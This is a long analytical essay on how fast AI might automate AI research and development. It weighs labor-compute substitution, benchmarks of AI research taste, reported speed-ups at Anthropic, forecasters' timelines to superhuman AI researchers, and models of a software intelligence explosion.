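If ρ is −0.6, doubling the pace of AI progress would take an implausibly large labor uplift. Doubling is quite possible at −0.2 and not out of the question at −0.4, the value from US manufacturing. Estimates of the actual uplift aren't precise enough to choose between −0.2 and −0.4. But the choice matters a lot for further speedup, because tripling the pace would take about four times as much labor as doubling it at −0.2 and about thirty times as much at −0.4.

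This assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend, which Tadepalli disputes. In the CES formula, multiplying both inputs by the same amount multiplies the pace by that amount, whatever the value of ρ. If Anthropic's research compute grew in step with its labor, the acceleration would have happened even if labor could not replace compute at all, so it would not be evidence against the strong bottleneck views.

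We also can't tell from the acceleration how much Anthropic relied on methods that work only at large scale, because its training runs kept growing throughout. Davidson counts METR's statement that it saw "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as some evidence against this reliance, but he changed his view of compute limits only a little and still finds it plausible that they will slow progress later. If ρ is near −0.4, the first sign would be that Anthropic's AI keeps getting much better at research while the company's overall pace levels off at two to three times its old level.

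## How much depends on the talent and judgment of researchers

AI engineers that can build anything on request speed up research only while engineering is the bottleneck. Suppose a company has enough chips for 20 experiments a month but can write the code for only ten, and one idea in ten works. AI engineers that code instantly would let the company run all 20 and find two improvements a month instead of one. Chips would then be the limit, and faster engineering would add nothing. If the company's researchers picked better ideas, so that three in ten worked, it would find six improvements a month with the same engineers and chips.

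Some of these decisions require knowledge of the whole system, which an engineer may lack even if they can build each part perfectly. The skeptical reader who told Greenblatt in January 2025 that senior researchers would still set the pace gave the example of two improvements that conflict. One may need a model to hold its internal data in a certain form, while the other saves time on the chip by holding it in a different form. The company must then drop one or find a clever way to combine them, and a leading model contains a great many such improvements.

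### Number, speed and quality

AI can give a company more workers, faster workers or better ones. A worker who is ten times as fast can do everything ten ordinary workers could, by taking their jobs one after another, and doesn't have to coordinate with nine colleagues. Ten ordinary workers can't do everything the fast one could, because they can't usefully share work such as tracking down a fault.

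Economists often describe this loss with an exponent:

$$\text{equivalent speed-up} = N^{\lambda}$$

*N* is how many times as many workers the company has, and λ is 1 if dividing the work loses nothing and lower otherwise. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) use a λ of about 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Having ten times as many workers is as good as making everyone 5 times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.3.

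Copies of one AI may also think too much alike. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six leading models to propose experiments based on recent papers about language models. The four larger models each tried every paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team. For one paper, all eight attempts began with the same experiment.

More workers and greater speed can't always make up for a lack of quality. If nobody at a company can tell a promising result from a fluke, a thousand more people with the same weakness won't help much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that human labor can remain the bottleneck if AI agents lack taste and so help with only some steps of research. Each additional agent then helps less.

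### Why companies have not hired more engineers

The skeptical reader argued that if engineering limited progress, rich AI companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove the limit. Academic researchers and open-source developers also try many ideas, and companies can read the results for free. The reader concluded that AI companies already had about as much mid-level engineering as they could use.

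Greenblatt replied that no company can hire people who are as fast and cheap as the AI he had in mind. A company also has to recruit and train each person separately, while it can train an AI once and run as many copies as it needs that day. He added that AI companies seem to want fast, capable engineers about as much as they want research scientists, which would be odd if they had more engineering than they could use.

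Greenblatt is right that hiring decisions are weak evidence about the value of speed. In a company of 4,000 people with a λ of 0.3, doubling the staff would add only 23% to effective labor, while doubling everyone's speed would add 100%. The company might reasonably decide that doubling its staff was not worth 4,000 more salaries, even though it would gain a great deal from faster staff.

The hiring argument is a reason not to treat AI engineers as simply a larger staff. If the last few hundred engineers added little, AI that works at human speed and needs as much supervision would also add little, apart from being cheaper. But the argument doesn't settle the reader's main claim, that faster engineers would still have to wait for senior researchers to decide what to do. Companies can't get much more of that judgment by hiring, because only a limited number of people have it. The claim depends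 on how much a shortage of good judgment hurts research and on whether AI can supply that judgment.

### A company with slower and weaker researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland gauge the value of research labor by asking what would happen if a company had much less of it. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing on H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
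|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The different lengths of time represent different speeds. In a year, people who think at one-fiftieth of normal speed get about a week's work done, and AI that thinks 50 times as fast as normal gets 50 years' work done. The number of chips changes only to keep the total amount of computing the same.

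Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieved. He argues that if losing that much labor slows progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is that the automated company would make software progress 20 times faster.

This assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland defend the assumption by imagining aliens who have as many chips as we do but think 50 times as slowly and have no researchers better than our median. An ordinary human company would look to them much as the automated company looks to us. They could wrongly argue that faster and better researchers would hardly help. We could be making the same mistake, unless we have some reason to think that human researchers are already close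 to a limit.

Greenblatt and Lifland also list reasons why the slow company might lose more than the automated company gains. People lose time getting started and switching between tasks, which hurts more in a week than in a year. The best researchers probably matter more than typical ones. The slow company loses its best people, while the automated company mostly gains more people as good as the best it already had. A company that has balanced its spending between people and chips may also lose more from a shortage of people than it gains from a surplus.

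That last objection is stronger than it first appears. With Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents, the slow company has roughly 160 times less labor than the normal one, and the automated company has roughly 160 times more, before counting any difference in ability. In the CES formula, with equal weights on labor and compute, the results are:

| ρ | Slow company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 times slower | 13 times faster |
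| −0.2 | 23 times slower | 6.8 times faster |
| −0.4 | 39 times slower | 4.2 times faster |

The harder it is to substitute labor and chips for each other, the more the slow company suffers and the less the automated company gains. Anyone sure that the slow company would be crippled may therefore have reason to expect less from automation. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because AI research has kept advancing even as its compute grew enormously.

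A reader raised a different problem, which is that the slow company would do badly partly because the field developed its methods for companies with far more people per chip. The slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher and not enough time to finish an ordinary training run. If researchers had always been slow, they would have built training runs that finish in a day and automated much more of the testing. A company with those methods would be a fairer comparison, but the reader had no idea how well it would do. Another reader thought a speed-up of 10 was more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

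For one-month engineers, even a tenfold speedup would be far too high an estimate. The automated company has better judgment, more speed and more workers in every part of the research. One-month engineers would add speed and workers only to engineering, while about 4,000 people continued to choose the projects at their usual pace. A larger gain would require AI to help choose the projects too.

### Whether AI is acquiring judgment

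The skeptical reader thought AI's research judgment had barely improved between GPT-3 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Someone replied that an ability can improve steadily for years without producing anything useful, as long as it remains well below human level, and later measurements support this.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results after someone else has set the problem. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. One sample task, which is not part of the test, is to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text in nine languages from a pool ten times as large. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Every participant gets the same coding agent, so coding skill makes little difference.

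Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Each expert read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours and then worked under the same rules as the models, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for scoring the models. If the best expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model reached the same result in 20, the model scores 2.

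Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The reader who saw no progress was looking at GPT-4, which scored 0.03, and o1, which scored 0.07. The score had roughly doubled but was still less than a tenth of the experts'. Since December 2025, the best score has doubled about every three months.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because later hours of computing usually bring smaller improvements, so a model that ends up only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's best result many hours earlier.

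If this skill carried over to all of a company's research, a score of 2.3 would be like having 2.3 times the experiment compute. With equal weights on labor and compute, software progress would be 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, before counting any gain from faster engineering. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are quick to score and fit on one chip, so the gain on large experiments could be much smaller.

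The models also had a clear weakness in telling real improvements from chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no inventions, meaning components that did not already exist in the literature, in 540 of the models' final submissions. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this is not evidence that people are better at inventing.

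*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic, reports a test based on 129 moments in the company's own research from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which had information about how the session ended, then chose between that proposal and what the researcher had done. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

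These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 others, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, AI would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in about two thirds of their decisions. Anthropic's result therefore shows that AI can give a useful second opinion, particularly when a researcher is stuck, but not that it should take over the decisions. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the result depends on Claude's opinion of what would have happened.

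Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two people had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

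### When the goal is less clear

AI has done worse on Epoch AI's own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The models that Hong tested in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, still fell short of the standard for employees. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings.

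These results can all be right because they cover different kinds of judgment. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes choosing a goal from choosing how to pursue it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the second kind. They gave each model a problem and a score, so a model that tried something foolish would soon see the score fall. Epoch's tasks have no such score. A model drafting an article has to decide for itself which result matters, and it gets no feedback if it picks the wrong one.

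Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of their tasks to check how much it helps, and Claude Opus 5.0's result dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is harsh because the experts could see their scores. But the drop fits with what happened at Epoch. Opus 5.0 built its own test, often from public data picked as a likely match for the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Models may therefore be getting better at working without a ready-made measure of progress.

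Kanke's study comes closer to testing how well models choose what to research. The models proposed 415 small experiments, and AI reviewers considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of. The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. When they picked the best of five, they chose the idea the reviewers valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the first idea they wrote down worked about as well as using their top choice.

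Kanke had no human researchers to compare with, and people may not be reliable at this either. Anthropic asked safety researchers to compare research proposals for a test called TASTE, and their initial ratings predicted other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic then had the researchers discuss their ratings and kept the comparisons the researchers were confident about. For the 92 comparisons in the final test, Anthropic estimated that people would agree with the answers 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

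How much this weakness would hold back a company with one-month engineers depends on how much of the work is choosing directions. Favaro and Clark argue that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. They say that companies mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and they estimate that setting directions is less than 10% of the work. If people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the labor uplift to 20. But the share may not stay that small. Anthropic's employees already have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and someone has to choose among them. If choosing took four times as long because AI had produced more options, the limit would fall to 5.

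As Kanke notes, METR looked at how four leading AI companies were using agents in February and March 2026 and saw no sign that any company was letting agents decide its research agenda or budget. Kanke suggests testing how well agents can make these decisions by giving an agent a fixed research budget to divide among its own ideas, letting it change its plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

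## How long from one-month engineers to full automation

The time from one-month engineers to full automation of AI R&D depends on how much more progress AI needs and how fast companies make it. The remaining progress is easiest to measure in years at the old pace, meaning the pace before AI contributed much. Dividing those years by the overall speed-up gives the calendar time. If the gap is three years at the old pace and the speed-up is constant, closing it takes 2.5 years with a speed-up of 1.2, 1.5 years with a speed-up of 2, and about 7 months with a speed-up of 5.

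If the speed-up grows along the way, as in Greenblatt's differential equation, the gap closes sooner. If it starts at 2 and grows by a fixed percentage with each month's worth of progress, reaching 5 by the end of the gap, a three-year gap takes just under a year.

| Gap at the old pace | Constant 1.2 | Constant 2 | Constant 5 | Rising from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 months | 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.9 months |
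| 3 years | 30 months | 18 months | 7.2 months | 11.8 months |
| 6 years | 60 months | 36 months | 14.4 months | 23.6 months |

Doubling the gap lengthens the wait as much as halving the speed-up does, and forecasters disagree about the gap at least as widely as they do about the speed-up. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, a factor of 2.3. In 2025, estimates of the distance from reliable month-long software work to a superhuman coder ran from 17 months (Jurkovic) to 62 months (FutureSearch), a factor of 3.7. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people working without AI would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Together, the two stages would take 5.4 to 9.2 years at the old pace, so a company moving twice as fast would still need 2.7 to 4.6 years.

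Some forecasters have since shortened their estimates of the gap. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. His median estimate was that horizons double every four months, so the lower requirement cut the gap by about six months even without faster progress. An AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would still need a 12-fold increase to reach a year, and perhaps another four- to sixfold increase to do so at 80% reliability. That is about six doublings, or two years. Full automation requires more, because an automated coder takes over only the coding.

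Davidson concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was closer to full automation, and approaching it faster, than he had thought.

### A one-month coder plus "a few years"

In a 2025 online discussion of METR's first horizon results, one participant said that AGI within a few years would look much more plausible once AI could complete month-long, self-contained software tasks, such as those a smart intern might do in the first month. Another agreed, but pointed out that the few years would start only when AI reached that level, so the total time to AGI would also include the time it took to get there.

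The second participant started from a horizon of 1.5 hours, the preliminary figure for o3. Reaching 167 hours takes 6.8 doublings, or about 24 months if each takes three and a half months. Adding two years for the second stage put AGI in 2029, later than the most aggressive forecasts of the time. If horizons on realistic work doubled only every seven months, AGI would arrive two years later than that. The participant later noticed that the estimate omitted some factors that would lengthen it, including the difference between 50% and 80% reliability and the messiness of real work.

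A forecaster in the same discussion was less sure that the stages were separate. With a four-month doubling time, his model usually put AGI after 2027, but AI's help with research along the way could bring the date close to 2027.

The timing of the first stage is now mostly settled. If the task horizon had doubled every three and a half months after OpenAI released o3, it would have reached about 65 hours by November 2026, 19 months later. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of only about 10 hours. METR measured about a working week, which is much closer to the faster schedule. Redwood Research published Greenblatt's estimate that AI had reached a one-month horizon by March 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check, about a year ahead of even the faster schedule.

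The estimate of a "few years" is still untested, but it can no longer be read as calendar time, because AI began to speed up research before it reached a one-month horizon on METR's tasks. If the second stage requires two years of progress at the old pace, progress that is 1.7 times as fast would complete it in 14 months. If AI reaches a one-month horizon in mid-2027, the second stage would then end in the second half of 2028.

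### The AI Futures Project's revision

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment to infer that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* story reached 1.7 only around April 2027, so events were about five months ahead of the story on this measure. In August, the group had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the story's pace.

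The group converted the speed-up into a date by selecting the simulations from its existing AI Futures Model that matched METR's estimate. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. The group also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
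| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software R&D uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software progress can sustain its own acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extending the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

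February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. It comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model, and in the typical one, AI already matched the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That level of taste is inferred from the acceleration, so if Anthropic's researchers also had more chips to work with, as Tadepalli argues, the filter overestimates AI's taste. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less steeply.

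The research-taste method uses the recent pace of progress but assumes no further acceleration. It therefore relies mainly on the faster rise in benchmark scores, and less on METR's less well-supported guess about how much of it AI caused.

Uplift extrapolations are sensitive to the growth rate. In August, Kokotajlo extrapolated uplift for coding alone. He estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate would take 21 months, until spring 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, it would take 15 months, until late 2027. Lifland and colleagues suspect that an exponential curve underestimates growth, but also that employees overstate their uplift.

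Nearly all of these methods use data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, but his estimate relies on the same data.

All the update's authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Timelines have shortened considerably since August, when Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Halstead gave only a 60% chance that an automated coder, a lower bar, would exist by January 2030.

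Other people who took METR's findings seriously did not go as far as this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who also revised his forecast that month, expected superintelligence by 2030.

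### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Better AI makes researchers more productive, so they improve the software faster, and the next AI arrives sooner and helps them even more. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, describes the same possibility as a 2x speed-up that soon becomes 4x and then 8x.

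Compounding can fit many years' worth of progress into one year. Suppose overall progress is now twice as fast as before, and the pace doubles after each further year's worth of progress. The first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three months and the third takes six weeks. Together they take ten and a half months, and if the pattern continues, the total never exceeds a year. But if the pace doubles only after every three years' worth, the first three years' worth take 18 months and the total can approach three years. The conclusion therefore depends on how much AI has to improve before it doubles the pace again.

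Each doubling of the overall speed-up also takes much more labor than the last. If labor and experiment compute have equal weights, as Cotra assumes, and software supplies two thirds of progress, an overall speed-up of 2 takes a labor uplift of about 6. A speed-up of 4 takes about 30 and a speed-up of 8 takes about 132, even if discoveries never get harder.

Anthropic staff's estimates of the uplift tripled in six months, from about 4 in April to about 12 in October. Suppose the true uplift starts at 6 and also triples every six months. The overall speed-up then grows from 2 to 5.3 in a year, and the company makes 3.4 years' worth of progress in that time, enough to close a three-year gap.

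Diminishing returns could remove most of that acceleration. Suppose software efficiency used to double twice a year, and each doubling beyond the old trend makes further progress 25% harder. With the same growth in uplift, the overall speed-up rises only from 2x to about 2.5x over the year, which amounts to 2.3 years of progress at the old rate. Nobody knows how quickly AI discoveries are getting harder, so both outcomes are plausible.

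Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise R&D productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They roughly estimated that the actual gain since coding agents appeared was 9% per point, though it seemed to be increasing.

Cotra's higher estimate of labor uplift doesn't clearly change that result. Anthropic's models recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's own version of the index. If the uplift went from 1 to 10 over those 29 points, each point raised it by about 8%. If it went from 2 to 10 in the last six months, each point raised it by about 12%. Both figures are below the threshold, but even if the feedback can't sustain itself, the pace can keep rising for now because companies are still adding chips and people.

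Cotra's extrapolation naively assumes that AI will keep increasing researchers' output as it has recently. It would fail if the remaining work depended on abilities that AI is acquiring more slowly. Linch takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research is closer to a well-defined field like mathematics than to running a business, which AI still does badly. But METR measured progress mainly on well-defined tasks, so its evidence can't show whether the harder parts of research are as easy to automate.

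The extrapolation would also fail if the recent acceleration were a single jump. Linch thinks even that could lead to superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident of this.

### How the interval could be much longer

If the last tasks are much harder than the earlier ones, AI could do most research work well before it can do nearly all of it. Takeoff models often measure this gap in effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's earlier model and Epoch AI's GATE use the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them.

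Kwa's February 2026 model for METR uses an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

*E* is effective compute, *f* is the share of AI R&D that AI can automate, and *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which *f* is one half. The exponent *v* sets how quickly *f* rises as AI improves. Kwa treats automated work as almost instantaneous, so by Amdahl's law the labor uplift is 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 at 90% automation and 100 at 99%.

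In this model, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more progress than going from 50% to 90%. With Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute has to grow between 1,000-fold and 240-million-fold to get from 50% to 99%. Kwa assumed it was growing about 13-fold a year in January 2026. At that pace, that growth would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

A company that already has a large labor uplift is closer to full automation. The table compares Kwa's estimate of the labor uplift from coding agents at Anthropic with Cotra's later estimate.

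| Labor uplift | Share automated | Gap to 99% at the January pace | Time needed at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 to 6.9 years | 1.2 to 3.4 years |
| 10 | 90% | 1.4 to 3.9 years | 0.7 to 2.0 years |

The dispute over Anthropic's current uplift therefore affects the timeline in two ways, since a higher uplift means both faster progress and less left to do before full automation. Even with an uplift of 10, 99% automation could be about two years away if automation rises slowly.

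Kwa's median date for 99% automation was 2032. Some of his assumptions were deliberately conservative, including that AI never automates the last of the work. Slower automation and more steeply diminishing returns delayed the date most. Strongly diminishing returns alone moved it only to 2034, and it took both changes to move it past 2036. He thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

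Growth in computing power could also slow. In Kwa's figures, effective compute grows fivefold a year from software and another 2.6-fold from chips. If the growth from chips fell to 1.25-fold a year while software kept its pace, overall progress would be about 29% slower and a three-year gap would take 4.2 years. Software progress would probably slow too, because researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments. Kwa doesn't expect chip growth to slow that much until well after 2030, so a slowdown matters mainly if the gap is already long.

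Training time limits the fastest scenarios. A better training method makes AI a better researcher only after a company has used it to train a model. If the largest runs take three months, a company that goes from one-month engineers to full automation in seven months has time for only two in a row. The AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that delays left out of the forecasting model would make it take at least six months to get from an automated coder to AI better than top experts.

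### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was. They defined this as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

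The forecasters then supposed that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. This condition requires more than a one-month engineer can do, since that engineer fails half the time and works on better-defined tasks. So even the experts thought AI could surpass people at month-long research without tripling the pace of progress by 2029. They considered a tripling more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

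A doubling like the one METR estimates at Anthropic would not be enough by itself. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. If the pace is twice the survey's baseline then and grows steadily, it has to reach about 4.3 times the baseline by the end of 2028 to average three times the baseline over the period. The required speedup may be smaller, because frontier progress had already sped up in 2024, after the baseline period ended. Cotra's extrapolation would easily exceed it, but a single jump to twice the old pace probably still would not.

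The survey was a small pilot, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

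A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, probably erred in the same direction. In spring 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be about three and a half hours. In November, METR reported a 50% horizon of one week, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours at the ratios seen in earlier models. The median date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2028 among the superforecasters and 2030 among the experts.

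## Whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation

If AI engineers with a one-month task horizon double a company's pace of progress once, and the pace then stays constant, the company makes ten years' worth of progress in five. In an intelligence explosion, the pace keeps rising because each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Even full automation of AI R&D doesn't guarantee this. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short. They are responding to a 1965 quote from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one.

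Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a company that automates its research and then gets no more chips. If AI progress accelerates rapidly, it will probably do so through software, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

### The condition for acceleration

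Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of its software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The starting number would already be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 to do a human researcher's daily work. That comes to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current models.

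More researchers speed up progress, but they also use up the easy discoveries. Growth economists combine the two effects in one formula:

$$\text{pace} = c\,\frac{\left(L^{a}\,C^{1-a}\right)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

*A* is software efficiency, and the pace is its growth rate. *L* is research labor, *C* is experiment compute and *a* is the weight on labor. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. After full automation, *L* grows in proportion to *A*. If *C* stays fixed, this leaves:

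$$\text{pace} \propto A^{\,a\lambda-\beta} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{a\lambda}{\beta}$$

*r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research labor done so far doubles. As software improves, the pace of progress rises if *r* is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays constant if it is exactly 1. At an *r* of 1.5, each doubling of total labor yields one and a half doublings of efficiency, and therefore of AI labor, which is more than the one doubling needed to keep the pace constant. At an *r* of 0.7, it yields less than one doubling, so the pace falls.

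Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days, and doubling AI labor doubles the pace of progress when nothing else changes (*a*λ = 1). Each later doubling then takes 1.35 times as long as the one before if *r* is 0.7, and 0.79 times as long if *r* is 1.5.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Days needed, *r* = 0.7 | Days needed, *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 24 |
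| Third | 54 | 19 |
| Fourth | 73 | 15 |
| Fifth | 98 | 12 |
| Sixth | 132 | 9 |
| Seventh | 178 | 8 |

Seven doublings make the software 128 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, they take 20 months, and progress slows to an eighth of its initial pace. If *r* is 1.5, they take less than four months, and progress becomes five times as fast. If *r* stayed at 1.5, software would become infinitely efficient after only 145 days. That can't happen, so *r* has to drop below 1 eventually, though nobody knows how far off that point is.

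The difference is much smaller if extra labor helps less. Forethought's median assumption is that doubling AI labor speeds up research by only 23%. The seven doublings then take about nine months at an *r* of 0.7 and just under six at 1.5. Over a period this short, the company's starting pace matters more than whether *r* is above or below 1.

Even with an *r* below 1, software progress stays faster than it was before automation if the company keeps buying chips. If staff and chips had been growing at the same rate before automation, and chips continue to, the pace settles at 1/(1 − *r*) times the old one under the formula, which is 2 times for an *r* of 0.5 and 3.3 times for 0.7. Davidson likewise expects full automation to make AI progress 2 to 3 times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating.

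### Estimates from past research

One way to estimate *r* is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) does this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and earlier estimates of efficiency gains to measure software progress. Its central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

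Chan and colleagues projected the pace of progress after full automation using the average values for the three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and ignoring any limit from compute. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that pace, a year's worth of progress at the current rate would take five weeks.

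The 17 months also depends on λ and the starting pace, not only on *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hoped that the ratio of λ to β was still about right even if neither number was. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold rise takes about three years. Chan and colleagues start from the current pace, but full automation would probably cause a jump in pace first. If that jump made software progress 8 times as fast, a further tenfold rise would take about two months with their numbers and less than five months with the lower λ, provided that training runs could keep up.

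A bigger problem is that the central values of *r*, 1.2 to 1.9, apply when labor and compute grow together. Ho and Whitfill put the weight on compute at about two thirds, based on OpenAI's spending. With compute fixed, only a third of the effect remains, and *r* falls to between 0.40 and 0.63. Progress would then slow after the initial jump. With Chan and colleagues' λ and β, each doubling would take 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

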